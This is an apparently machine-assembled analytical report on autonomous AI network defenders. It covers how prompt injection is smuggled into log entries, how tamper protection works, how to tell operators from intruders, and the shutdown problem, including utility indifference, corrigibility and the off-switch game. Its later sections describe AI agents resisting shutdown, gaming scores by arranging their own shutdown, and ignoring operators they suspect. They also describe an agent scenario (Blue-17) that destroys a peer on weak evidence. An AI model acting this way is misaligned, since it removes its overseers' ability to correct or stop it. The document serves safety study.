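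Ordinary software then checks that the action is on the list, that the target has the right format, and that the finished command uses only approved programs and contains no dangerous characters. An injection that persuaded the model to wipe a disk would fail because the model has no way to request that action.

A separate language model acts as a filter, screening the main model's inputs and outputs. Koutidis and colleagues tested it on 200 hostile entries and 1,000 ordinary log lines. Without the filter, the main model recognised 25.0 percent of the hostile entries. With it, the system caught 94.5 percent and wrongly blocked one ordinary line. The median time per entry rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds, which is too slow for approving logins but tolerable when a person will review the action anyway. Adding a smaller model to screen entries first cut the median to 0.2 seconds but reduced the share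 caught to 58 percent.

The improvement from 25.0 to 94.5 percent measures the effect of the filter, not the list of actions. Most of the hostile entries were harmful requests from public chatbot tests, disguised as log entries, and the rest were altered versions of the same requests. None contained the plausible false evidence that worked so well for Pasquini and colleagues. The operator must also decide what happens to entries the filter blocks. If nobody examines them, an attacker could hide a real intrusion by making its log entry resemble an injection.

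A smaller live exercise tested the list. The researchers generated 54 alerts from three types of attack, and the model proposed 41 actions.

| Simulated attack | Proposed actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 address blocks | Right action, right target |
| Program giving an attacker remote control | 1 order to stop a process | Right action, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 4 address blocks | Wrong action: the account stayed active |

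The model was right in 36 of 41 cases, but all 36 came from one type of attack. According to Koutidis and colleagues, the format check would have rejected the wrong process, because the model had copied something that was not a process number. The four address blocks were on the list and correctly formatted, so they would have passed every check. The system carried out none of the 41 actions, because each required a person's approval. The researchers recommend running it with approval or a delay.

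The results of *PocketAgents*, the library that checks each agent's report before acting, show that strict checking can prevent a response to an attack. Of 18 trials of a simulated attack, 13 ended with a valid block that contained the attacker. In four others the agent's report failed the check, and in the last the agent decided to take no action. Every trial involved an attack, so the trials could not measure how often the agents would block a harmless party.

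### Checking the target as well as the action

A list of permitted actions cannot stop a system from taking a permitted action against the wrong target. In the live exercise, the four unsuitable blocks would not have harmed a bystander even if the system had carried them out, because the address in the log belonged to the attacker. If it had belonged to the company's payroll provider, the block would have passed the same checks, which test whether an address is valid but not who owns it.

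The operator can reduce this risk by having the defender check the target against information that outsiders cannot write to. Before blocking an address, the defender could look it up in a list of suppliers, customers and internal systems, and send any match to a person. It could also require evidence from a source the attacker does not control, such as a record of programs running on the affected server. Two log entries that repeat an outsider's text should count as one piece of evidence, even if they look different.

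Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model should have to cite the specific fields supporting any conclusion that activity is harmless. It would also help to require the model to cite the fields supporting a block before it acts. If every field the model cites contains text supplied by an outsider, the defender should choose a milder response or ask a person.

Mild, time-limited responses reduce the harm a successful provocation can do. Koutidis and colleagues also limit how many actions their system takes in each cycle and how soon it may repeat an action against the same target. None of these measures would protect a supplier whose computer an attacker had actually taken over. The defence would then have the correct target, and the remaining question would be whether acting against it is worth the disruption.

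### Automatic retaliation

Choosing the wrong target matters far more if the defender attacks it. In a Wired interview published in August 2014, Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a programme called MonsterMind. According to the Christian Science Monitor's summary, *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, he said the programme was "in the works", would look for traffic patterns that indicated a foreign cyberattack, and could fire back without any human involvement.

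Snowden objected that attackers often route their attacks through other countries. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". The NSA declined to comment on the specifics, so the public account of the programme comes largely from him.

*Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?*, a commentary on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, accepts automatic blocking as legitimate defence but objects to firing back. The break-even rule supports this distinction. A block affects the owner's own network, and the owner can lift it. Once a block is in place, a counterattack adds little protection and puts somebody else's systems at risk. If a counterattack would prevent a further $10,000 of loss but do $1 million of damage if it hit an innocent party, the defender would need to be 99 percent sure of its target.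 Because attacks can be forged or relayed, such confidence is very hard to reach in seconds. A congressional subcommittee concluded in 2010 that tracing could help establish an attack's origin afterwards, but that tracing every interaction was impractical.

Even a correctly aimed counterattack may do more damage than intended. Snowden also told Wired that the NSA accidentally disabled a major Syrian router in 2012 while trying to break into it, temporarily crippling the country's internet access.

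### How two defences could escalate

If two countries have automatic defences, a single forged attack can start an exchange between them, even when both systems follow their rules. Suppose an outsider attacks country A and makes the attack seem to come from country B. A's system fires back at B. B's system has no record of attacking anyone, so it classifies the counterattack as unprovoked and retaliates. A's system treats this as further evidence that B is hostile. The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* (2014) reports that Snowden feared this kind of escalation, in which the wrongly attacked state strikes back.

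An exchange between two defences escalates if each response is stronger than the attack that triggered it. If every response is r times as strong as the attack before it, the nth response is rⁿ times as strong as the original attack. At r = 1.5, the tenth response is about 58 times as strong. At r = 0.5, it is about a thousandth as strong, and the exchange would probably have stopped earlier because one side no longer detected an attack. If the defences only block each other, escalation is limited because neither can do more than cut the connection between them.

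This is an argument about what could happen. Snowden's hospital was hypothetical, and the 2014 reports describe no actual exchange between two retaliating systems. The observed cases are milder, involving systems with a single owner and no retaliation. In Sweden, for example, a health check kept restarting overloaded servers, which overloaded the rest. These cases confirm that automatic responses can reinforce one another faster than staff can work out why.

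The two governments could lower the risk by keeping each automatic response weaker than the attack that provoked it, but neither could verify the other's settings. Requiring a person to approve any action outside the owner's network is simpler and works even if only one side adopts it, because the exchange then has to wait for a human decision. The delay does little harm if the defender has already blocked the attack.

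## Telling a genuine operator from an intruder

An attacker can try to switch off an autonomous defensive system. Its operator must also be able to switch it off, for example when it is isolating healthy machines. The system therefore has to obey shutdown commands from its operator and refuse them from an intruder. This is difficult because an intruder with an administrator's password can send the same commands as the administrator.

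### Identical commands

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Its *Defense Impairment* lists disabling or modifying security tools as a separate technique. Attackers may stop a tool's services, change or delete its configuration files, or prevent it from updating. Administrators may have to take some of the same steps to repair a faulty defender, as Sophos's customers did in 2012.

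Intruders can also give an operator's commands through the operator's own tools. On 11 March 2026, an attack disrupted the network of Stryker, an American medical technology company. According to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*, security researchers at Cisco Talos think the attackers probably gained access to the console Stryker used to manage its devices. They reportedly reset the devices with the console's remote-wipe feature, so they needed no destructive software of their own. An administrator sends the same command when an employee loses a laptop. A detector examining a single wipe command would have found nothing wrong, although a sudden rush of them should have looked suspicious.

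### Tamper protection and its cost to owners

Tamper protection stops anyone without authority from disabling or altering the defender. Sophos' *Putting the dampener on tamperers* argues that its designers must assume attackers already have administrative rights and understand how the product works. Administrative rights alone are then not enough to switch off the defender, so the owner's staff also need some other way to prove their authority.

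One way to tell an operator from an intruder is to accept changes to security settings only through a particular route. Microsoft's *Prevent changes to security settings with Tamper Protection* explains that on a home computer, an administrator can change the protected settings in the Windows Security app, but other programs cannot. This separates a person from a malicious program reasonably well. It would work less well against an intruder who could open the app remotely.

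In a company, the security team controls Microsoft Defender's tamper protection centrally. To change protected settings on one computer, someone with the right permission logs in to a separate web portal and turns on troubleshooting mode. An intruder who controls only the computer cannot do this. The mode can take 15 minutes to start and ends after four hours, when the old settings return. Defender records the settings before and after, and notifies the computer's user.

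These limits make the mode less useful to an intruder, but they also slow a genuine repair. If a faulty defender is isolating 20 machines an hour, it can isolate another five before the mode starts. Once the mode is on, a local administrator can change most of the antivirus program's settings but cannot turn the program off.

Tamper protection can also mislead administrators. Many companies use a Windows system called Group Policy to apply settings to all their computers. Microsoft's *Tamper protection is preventing my security team from managing a device* explains that Defender ignores Group Policy changes to protected settings. These changes "might appear to succeed", according to Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection*, so an administrator could believe that a faulty setting was gone while it continued to block people's work. On Macs, by contrast, Defender shows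 the user a message when it blocks an action, according to Microsoft.

An operator should therefore check the defender's actual state after giving an order, preferably from another machine. The display on the affected computer may also wrongly show the defender working normally, because MITRE lists attacks that forge a security tool's display.

### Self-preservation in the AICA design

AICA is a proposed military agent that malware would try to find and destroy, so Kott makes self-defence and self-preservation a "key responsibility" of the agent. Kott and colleagues require it to stay hidden and resist compromise. But it must also accept direction from its human controller and supply data on request that helps the controller judge whether to trust it. Kott adds that in exceptional cases safety may require the agent to contact a human, enter a fail-safe mode or destroy itself.

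An agent can hide from malware and still answer its controller, as long as it can tell them apart. If it mistakes its controller for an intruder, it will use its malware defences against its owner. For example, a technician who inspects a vehicle's computer without the right key may find no trace of the agent, or may find a hidden program that disguises its messages as ordinary traffic and reasonably delete it as malware.

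The specification includes a procedure for taking orders. The agent asks its control centre what to do about, for example, a suspicious application. If it receives an authenticated reply, it checks whether it can carry out the command, then answers that it will or explains why it cannot. It then acts and reports the result. If no reply arrives, it decides for itself. The procedure does not cover replies that fail authentication.

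Kott and colleagues recommend authenticating with secret keys, kept in protected hardware where necessary, and detecting fake agents that join the network. A special chip can also record which software a device loaded at startup, although it would miss later changes. These measures can show that an order came from a device with the right key, but not who was using the device.

Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, expects direct human control of these agents to become impossible or be limited to decisions about particular destructive actions. An operator who seldom gives orders may not discover until an emergency that the key that authenticates those orders has expired, so someone should regularly test that the agent still accepts a shutdown order.

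### Blue-17 and the invalid reply

In *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019) imagine an agent, Blue-17, that receives a reply it cannot authenticate. Blue-17 guards a battlefield device such as an Android phone. Two other agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23, guard neighbouring devices, and a command node directs all three. The enemy is disrupting their communications.

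| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects activity by a hostile program, Red-35 |
| 0.22 | It asks the command node for instructions |
| 3 | Having had no answer, it asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 10 | It stops waiting for them |
| 12 | It isolates Red-35 |
| 23 | A late reply from Blue-23 arrives with an invalid signature |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software |
| 28.3 | It installs a copy of itself on Blue-23's device |

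When the reply arrives, Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 "may be compromised". The next step of the scenario treats the compromise as fact, although Blue-17 has received no further evidence.

An invalid signature has several possible causes. Enemy interference may have damaged the message, the two agents' keys may no longer match, or somebody else may have sent the reply in Blue-23's name. Malware in full control of Blue-23 might even have produced a valid signature with the agent's own key. If replies from healthy and compromised agents are equally likely to arrive with invalid signatures, the signature should not change Blue-17's estimate of the chance that Blue-23 is compromised. Blue-17 was right to ignore the reply, but it had little reason to destroy Blue-23.

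An enemy who knew about this behaviour could exploit it by sending badly signed messages in the names of healthy agents. The device accepted the replacement because Blue-17 had authenticated itself correctly, so a compromised Blue-17 with working keys could have replaced a healthy agent just as easily.

Blue-17 was more careful with Red-35. It was unsure of its detection, so it moved Red-35 into a decoy environment and watched it. It could have been similarly careful with Blue-23 by ignoring its advice, asking it to reply again and requesting proof of which software it was running. De Lucia and colleagues suggest requiring approval from several other devices before an agent copies itself to a new device, which would also have slowed the mistake. Kott and colleagues reprint the scenario in the AICA specification, although it allows destructive actions only on the computer where the agent resides.

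A defender could also mistake a genuine administrator for an intruder. If an administrator's key expired yesterday, a shutdown order they send today will fail authentication. The defender should refuse the order and tell the administrator why, but an expired key is not evidence that the administrator is an intruder.

### Fifty genuine orders and one hostile one

Suppose a company's defender receives 51 shutdown orders a year, 50 from genuine operators and one from an intruder with a stolen password. Suppose also that refusing a genuine order costs $10,000, because a faulty defender keeps disrupting work, and obeying the intruder's order costs $500,000. Refusing every order then costs $500,000 a year, the same as obeying every order. Refusing them all is cheaper than obeying them all only if obeying a hostile order costs more than 50 times as much as refusing a genuine one.

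A second, independent confirmation makes it much easier to tell a genuine operator from an intruder. Suppose the security desk calls the operator on a number already on file and asks whether the order is genuine. Suppose also that genuine operators confirm 49 of their 50 orders and miss one call, while an intruder answers the call and deceives the desk one time in ten.

| Policy | Genuine orders refused a year | Hostile orders obeyed a year | Annual cost |
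|---|---|---|---|
| Obey every order | 0 | 1 | $500,000 |
| Refuse every order | 50 | 0 | $500,000 |
| Obey only confirmed orders | 1 | 0.1 | $60,000 |

If each call delays a genuine order at a cost of $500, the delays add about $25,000 a year, but confirmation is still far cheaper than either alternative.

Most of the benefit disappears if the confirmation is not independent, because it then adds little evidence that the order is genuine. Suppose the company emails a code instead, and the intruder can read the operator's email 90 percent of the time. The hostile order then succeeds equally often, and the annual cost rises to $460,000, not counting delays.

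A failed confirmation makes an intruder more likely but does not prove there is one. With the telephone call, one genuine order and 0.9 hostile orders fail each year, so a failed call raises the chance that an order is hostile from 2 percent to 47 percent. That could justify briefly suspending the account's control over the defender. But slightly more than half of the people suspended would be genuine operators, who need another way to reach someone with authority.

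The defender's own alarms cannot serve as the second confirmation, because operators also switch off a defender when its alarm is false. If 40 of the 50 genuine orders arrive during false alarms and the hostile one arrives during a real attack, one in 41 orders given during an alarm is hostile, which is hardly more than the one in 51 among all orders.

### Comparing the designs

An owner can choose among several ways of handling shutdown orders or combine them.

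| Design | What an intruder needs | Cost to a genuine operator |
|---|---|---|
| Always obey | One stolen account | Almost none |
| Obey after stronger authentication | The account and a second proof, or a session already open | A short delay, or a lockout if the proof is lost |
| Require two people | Two accounts, or one account and a deceived approver | Waiting for the second person |
| Use a separate or physical channel | Access to that channel | Extra equipment, and perhaps a journey |
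| Fall back to a safe state when contact is lost | A way to cut the connection | Weaker protection during ordinary faults |

Always obeying commands may suit a defender whose loss would do little harm, such as one of several layers protecting a spare laptop. It also suits a short test on isolated machines, where being able to stop the defender quickly matters more than resisting intruders.

Stronger authentication can prevent an intruder from logging in with only a stolen password. After the attack on Stryker, CISA (2026) advised organisations to require phishing-resistant logins for powerful accounts. These logins typically use a physical security key, and a fake login page cannot collect anything that works on the real one. They may not help if the intruder takes over a computer where the operator has already logged in, so the defender should require fresh proof of identity with each shutdown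 order. The proof should also cover the time and the exact command. Otherwise, an intruder could record a genuine order and send it again months later.

CISA also advised requiring a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping devices. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes how this works in Intune, the management software named in CISA's alert. The system also covers actions such as running scripts and changing configurations. Nobody can approve their own request. After approval, the person who made the request must return to complete it.

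The delay can be serious in an emergency. Intune does not notify approvers of new requests, so the first administrator has to contact one directly, and a request expires after three days without progress. If a faulty defender isolates 20 machines an hour and the approver takes two hours to wake up and log in, the defender will isolate 40 machines during the wait.

An approval system can block the changes needed to fix it. Microsoft warns that if changes to administrators' roles require approval, nobody may be able to assign the roles that approvers need. Administrators then have to delete that rule and wait a few minutes before fixing the roles. A company should therefore rehearse an emergency stop with its real approvers before it relies on a two-person rule.

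An operator can stop the defender through a separate channel that an intruder on the main network cannot reach, such as a switch on the machine. In the Blue-17 design, De Lucia and colleagues place the agent outside the operating system it protects, so that malware in control of the operating system cannot disable or deceive it. An administrator who controls only the operating system cannot stop the agent either, so the design would need a separate channel.

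*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports on a NATO workshop that considered physically separating autonomous agents from the lethal functions of weapons. A person or simpler equipment would control those functions, so even a rogue agent could not reach them. A network's owner could likewise install a switch that disconnects the defender from the equipment that isolates machines. The defender would still detect attacks, but its isolation commands would have no effect. This works even if the defender misidentifies the operator, because the switch does not depend on the defender's judgment.

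With a physical switch, whoever guards the room has to identify the operator. Reaching the switch also takes time, and if the nearest authorised person is three hours away, the faulty defender isolates 60 more machines before they arrive. The operator's channel must also be separate in practice from anything an intruder can use. Windows, for example, has a safe mode for repairs that starts the computer with few extra programs, and MITRE lists its use as an attack technique because security software may not start in that mode.

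The workshop report also raises the possibility of sealing an agent's rules so that any change makes it destroy itself. This would stop an intruder from turning the agent against its owner. But the intruder could then remove the agent by altering a single rule, and an operator correcting a bad rule could destroy it by accident.

If a defender falls back to a safe state when its operator cannot reach it, an intruder can limit what it does by cutting the connection. AICA's procedure instead lets the agent decide for itself when no answer comes. An intruder then gains less by cutting the connection, but the agent has the most freedom when nobody can correct it. Blue-17 waits less than three seconds for its command node to answer, too little time for a person even to read the request.

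A reasonable compromise is to let a defender that is cut off from its operator keep detecting attacks and taking mild, reversible actions, but not let it delete data or overwrite other machines. Which actions are safe depends on the setting. An office defender could wait for contact before isolating a payment server, while a defender on a moving vehicle might have to block a command that would disable the brakes. The defender should also keep trying to reach its operator. De Lucia and colleagues note that it would be undesirable for Blue-17 to learn from experience not to ask its command node because asking is usually fruitless.

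### When the authorised operator is the wrongdoer

Authentication cannot detect bad intentions. An administrator who plans to steal customer records can log in with a genuine security key, answer the confirmation call and pass every other identity check before ordering the defender to switch off.

A two-person rule is the most direct protection, because the administrator must persuade or deceive a colleague. It fails if the two conspire or if the colleague approves requests without reading them. CISA also recommends giving each role only the permissions its daily work requires. An administrator who manages one office's laptops would then be unable to switch off the defender on the payment server.

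If one administrator must be able to suspend the defender alone, the owner can limit the consequences. The order might suspend it on a few machines for an hour, alert every other operator and leave a record on a system that the administrator cannot alter. Someone who stole the administrator's credentials could still use that hour, but the other operators would receive the alert, and the defender would restart even if nobody noticed the theft.

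A defender should not be able to refuse a recognised operator's order because it classifies the order as harmful. A faulty defender may classify every shutdown order that way because it has wrongly detected an attack, and the operator would then be unable to stop it when stopping it mattered most. The defender can safely report the problem to a second person, but people should make the decision. Whether a defender might have reasons of its own to refuse is a separate question.

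### When two operators disagree

Two honest operators can also give opposite orders. A network administrator might see the defender isolating healthy servers and order it to stop, while a security analyst sees signs of a real intrusion and orders it to continue. Both have valid credentials, so better authentication would not help. The defender should not choose between the orders using its own estimate of the attack, because the operators disagree about whether that estimate is right.

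Under a two-person rule, nothing changes unless both people agree. This is sensible for a request to wipe 1,000 laptops, since a rejection leaves them intact. But if one person rejects a request to stop a faulty defensive system, the disruption continues. Intune also refuses a new request for an item that already has one pending, so an old, unresolved request could block an urgent one.

An owner can avoid this by requiring more people to approve some orders than others. Any one operator could pause new isolations for 30 minutes, while detection continued and existing blocks stayed in place. Two people would have to agree to switch the defender off completely or end the pause early. The pause would also alert a named manager with the final say, and that manager would need a deputy for nights and holidays.

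An intruder with one stolen account could use the same pause, and ransomware can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes. The owner might therefore exempt a few critical servers from the one-person rule and accept slower shutdowns there. The number of pauses also needs a limit, or the intruder could keep renewing them. Microsoft limits troubleshooting mode to eight hours a day on each device, which would be far too long here. A company might allow each operator one pause a night and require a second person to approve any more.

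## Judging whether a defender has reasons to resist its operators

A defender might receive a valid order to stop, recognise the operator who gave it, and keep running. An ordinary bug could cause this. More troublingly, the system might keep running because doing so helps it achieve the objective its designers gave it. Staying on would then be an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with its other goals. Words such as "goal", "reason" and "prefer" are shorthand here for how a system selects its actions, and don't imply that it fears shutdown.

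### Why most goals favour staying on

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves from harm "unless explicitly counteracted". The argument does not assume a survival instinct. In an example from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off on the way, so preventing that helps it complete the errand.

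*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and shutdown is a state it can never leave. Suppose a defender can settle permanently in any of ten states, including shutdown, and each state has a different reward, assigned at random. If only the long-run average reward counts, the best policy is to settle in the state with the highest reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in one case out of ten, so the best policy avoids it in the other nine.

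The general theorem compares all the ways of rearranging a set of rewards among the states. When several other permanent states are within reach, more arrangements favour ending up in one of them than favour shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most possible scoring rules, including rules quite unlike the real one, make it best to stay alive.

The theorem applies only to an agent that follows the best possible policy, sees the whole environment and gives the distant future as much weight as the present. A real defender sees only part of its network, and trained programs seldom find the best policy. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. A larger limitation is that the theorem counts arrangements of rewards, while designers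 choose rewards deliberately, as the original paper acknowledges. The theorem gives designers good reason not to assume that an agent will accept shutdown by default, but they cannot use it to predict what any particular defender will do.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they offer no extended argument for this. A defender could cause serious trouble without accumulating resources, because it might only need to disable one administrator's account to keep itself running.

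### What a security goal adds

A program built to clean a laptop gains nothing by continuing to run once it has finished. Keeping a network secure is a goal that is never finished, and a defender can't pursue it while switched off. The goal therefore seems to give the defender an unusually strong reason to avoid shutdown, though this depends on how the designers turn the goal into a score.

Suppose 100 time steps remain. An attacker will control a server for five of them if the defender stays on, or for 40 if an operator switches the defender off.

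| Scoring rule | Score if it stays on | Score if it is off | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per secure step, counted after shutdown too | 95 | 60 | On |
| One point per secure step, counted only until shutdown | 95 | 0 | On |
| Minus one per compromised step, counted after shutdown too | −5 | −40 | On |
| Minus one per compromised step, counted only until shutdown | −5 | 0 | Off |

All four rules are meant to keep the network secure, but the last rewards the defender for getting itself switched off. The second CAGE challenge only deducts points, so a designer who borrowed its scoring and stopped counting points at shutdown would create this incentive. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model in which every state except shutdown has a negative reward. The agent shuts itself down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly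 safe but not very useful.

Under the other three rules, a security goal does strengthen the argument. The defender's existing abilities also matter. Its job includes disabling accounts and isolating machines, so it already has the means to resist its operators, whereas a chess program would need new abilities to interfere with them.

A broader goal might remove the conflict. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have several goals, and that staying on can help with one while harming another, such as respect for human preferences. If a defender loses points for interrupting legitimate work, shutting it down during a false alarm should improve its score, but it must recognise the false alarm to have this reason to accept shutdown. A defender that has mistaken a backup for ransomware will calculate that shutdown would expose the company to a serious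 attack, however heavily its designers penalise disruption.

### Making the score the same either way

One response is to make the agent indifferent between shutting down and continuing. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, developed this idea by imagining a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turned against people. The AI could defeat this precaution by taking control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent to the explosion.

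Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examined a version with a shutdown button. Their definition of a corrigible agent asks for more than accepting correction and shutdown without manipulation. The agent should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' control as it changes itself or builds other systems. For the button alone, they set five conditions:

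1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to get right. Suppose a defender expects 100 points if nobody presses the shutdown button and gets 10 for shutting down when somebody does. Reducing the chance of a press from 50 to 40 percent raises its expected score from 55 to 64, so it would give up nearly nine points elsewhere to interfere with the button. If shutting down earned 150 points, the defender would gain by provoking a press, perhaps by isolating healthy machines until an operator shut it down.

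Utility indifference adds a correction that makes the two expected scores equal. Let N be the score the agent expects from its normal goal if nobody presses the button, and S the score it expects from shutting down properly if somebody does. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives the shutdown score plus

correction = N − S

In the example, the correction is 100 − 10 = 90, so the defender expects 100 points whether or not the button is pressed. It recalculates the correction for each action it considers, so it stays indifferent as its prospects change. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down on command and will not give up any of its normal score merely to change the chance that the button is pressed.

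They also prove that this is not enough, because the agent will not accept even a tiny loss to make the systems it creates obey the button. The imagined agent Blue-17 installed a copy of itself on another device. If including a stop command in the copy took one extra second, a defender with this scoring would leave it out, because the correction would make up for any loss in S.

The second failure is that before anyone presses the button, the agent chooses as if nobody ever will, so it can raise its expected score by arranging a press whenever things go badly. Soares and colleagues use the example of a coin toss worth 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin shows heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. A defender could likewise raise its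 expected score by arranging its own shutdown whenever an intruder was winning, which is when the company would need it most.

Even with a perfect rule, designers would still have to define shutdown. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent running heavy machinery should stop the machinery immediately, which might endanger people nearby. Similarly, a defender's designers have to decide whether the 20 machines it has isolated should stay isolated after it shuts down.

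*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes the opposite solution, an agent whose goal is its own shutdown. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. The paper argues that the risk of such an agent manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious. A network defender with this goal would have a further weakness, because an intruder could remove it just by giving it access to its own off switch.

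### Interrupting a system while it learns

A defender that keeps learning after installation could come to avoid its operators. Suppose staff stop it whenever it is about to isolate the payment server during the day, but nobody is there to stop it at night. It then receives rewards only for isolating the server at night, so it may learn to wait until the staff have gone home.

Orseau and Armstrong addressed this in 2016 with safe interruptibility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that this approach treats an interruption as temporarily forcing the agent to behave differently. Off-policy learning methods can learn about one way of behaving from data produced by another. If there are limits on how often interruptions happen, these methods learn the same best policy they would have learned without any. The defender in the example, if trained this way, would not learn to wait for nightfall.

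Safe interruptibility solves a learning problem, but it does not ensure that the best policy permits shutdown. A defender might learn to disable a remote administration service because intruders often use it, even though operators need the same service to stop the defender. Safe interruptibility would leave that policy in place, and the defender would also learn nothing from being stopped. If staff interrupted it because isolating the payment server was a mistake, and its reward does not count that mistake, it will try to isolate the server again.

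### Removing preferences about how long to run

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about why the problem is hard. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If the agent meets six conditions, it reliably prevents the press when it prefers the result of staying on, and reliably causes it when it prefers the result of shutdown. Most of the conditions are forms of consistency, such as preferring A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. Another is that the agent neither likes nor dislikes tampering with the button for its own sake.

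The second theorem makes it unlikely that a useful agent will lack such a preference. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts, but the same argument applies to a defender that blocks between zero and five attacks. Suppose that between runs of the same length, the defender always prefers the one in which it blocks more attacks, and that for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or considers them equally good. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The defender can be neutral about at most six of these pairs, because each of the six long runs can be exactly as good as only one short run. In at least 30 pairs, it therefore prefers one run to the other, which gives it a reason to influence the button.

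The third theorem shows that an agent that sometimes accepts less now for more later will also, in some cases, accept a loss now to influence the button later, and the more patient the agent is, the larger the loss it will accept. Patience is useful in a defender because watching an intruder in a decoy for an hour may work better than acting at once.

Thornley proposes solving this by dropping the assumption that the agent can rank any two outcomes. The agent would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Under utility indifference, by contrast, one extra point of utility for either option is enough to make the agent prefer it. Thorstad describes a 2026 attempt by Cullen and colleagues to train such agents to collect coins on small grids, where some moves lengthened the game. The agents learned to choose different lengths about equally often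 and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each length.

Thorstad objects that this can greatly reduce performance. If a longer game offers a thousand coins and a shorter one offers a single coin, the ideal agent of this kind still chooses each game half the time. A defender with no preference about how long it runs would also have no reason to stop an intruder from switching it off. Its tamper protection would have to come from separate software.

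### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take a different approach, in which the agent accepts shutdown because it learns from the operator's decision. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It proposes an action whose true value to the human is U. It can act immediately and receive U, switch itself off and receive 0, or defer by letting the human decide.

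If the human knows U and chooses well, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Writing E for an average over the robot's uncertainty, the three choices are worth

acting alone = E[U]

switching off = 0

deferring = E[max(U, 0)]

The larger of U and 0 is never less than either, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

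Suppose a defender proposes to isolate a server. It estimates an 80 percent chance that the attack is real, which would make isolation worth +10, and a 20 percent chance that the alarm is false, which would make isolation worth −20. Acting alone has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A perfectly informed operator would allow the isolation only if the attack were real, so deferring has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The defender therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, because the operator can prevent the expected loss from a false alarm.

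This incentive requires both an uncertain agent and a competent human. If the defender were certain that isolation was worth +10, the operator could not improve the decision and might make a mistake. If the operator approved half of all proposals at random, deferring would be worth only 2, less than acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent should not always defer, and note that a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery should not give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's judgment is imperfect, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

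Designers cannot simply make a defender as uncertain as possible, because exaggerated uncertainty makes it less useful. Uncertainty also may not lead an agent to defer when the human is not its only source of information. The agent might disable its off switch, gather the other information and decide for itself. A network defender has another source because it can always collect more logs. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which analyses human override as a hindrance to an agent whatever its goal, notes that deference therefore depends on both how uncertain the agent is and where it can get information.

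### When the answer may come from an impostor

The original game assumes that the human is genuine. The calculation below is an illustrative extension to a defender that cannot be sure who is answering. Suppose that with probability q the answer comes from an impostor who always chooses the worse option. The impostor stops good isolations, which yields 0, and allows bad ones, which yields 0.2 × (−20) = −4. Deferring is now worth

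(1 − q) × 8 + q × (−4) = 8 − 12q

Acting alone is still worth 4, so it becomes the better choice once q exceeds one third. At q = 0.5, deferring is worth only 2. The defender is still uncertain about the server and the genuine operator is still perfectly informed, but the defender no longer has an incentive to defer because it suspects the operator.

The more confident the defender is, the less suspicion this takes:

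| Chance that isolation is right | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a genuine operator | Acting alone wins once q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

At the imagined company in the previous section, about 2 percent of shutdown orders (one in 51) were hostile. If answers to the defender's proposals were hostile equally often, a defender that was 80 percent sure of an attack would still gain by deferring to its operators, but one that was 99 percent sure would gain almost nothing. The danger is that a faulty defender may be 99 percent sure that a false alarm is a real attack.

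The calculation assumes that an impostor is equally likely to answer whether or not there is an attack. If impostors answered only during real attacks, they could block justified isolations but never approve mistaken ones. In the 80 percent case, the defender would then do better acting alone only if an impostor answered in more than half of real attacks. Under either assumption, an intruder could send many badly forged orders. Even if none fooled the defender, they might raise its estimate of q until it ignored the genuine operator as well.

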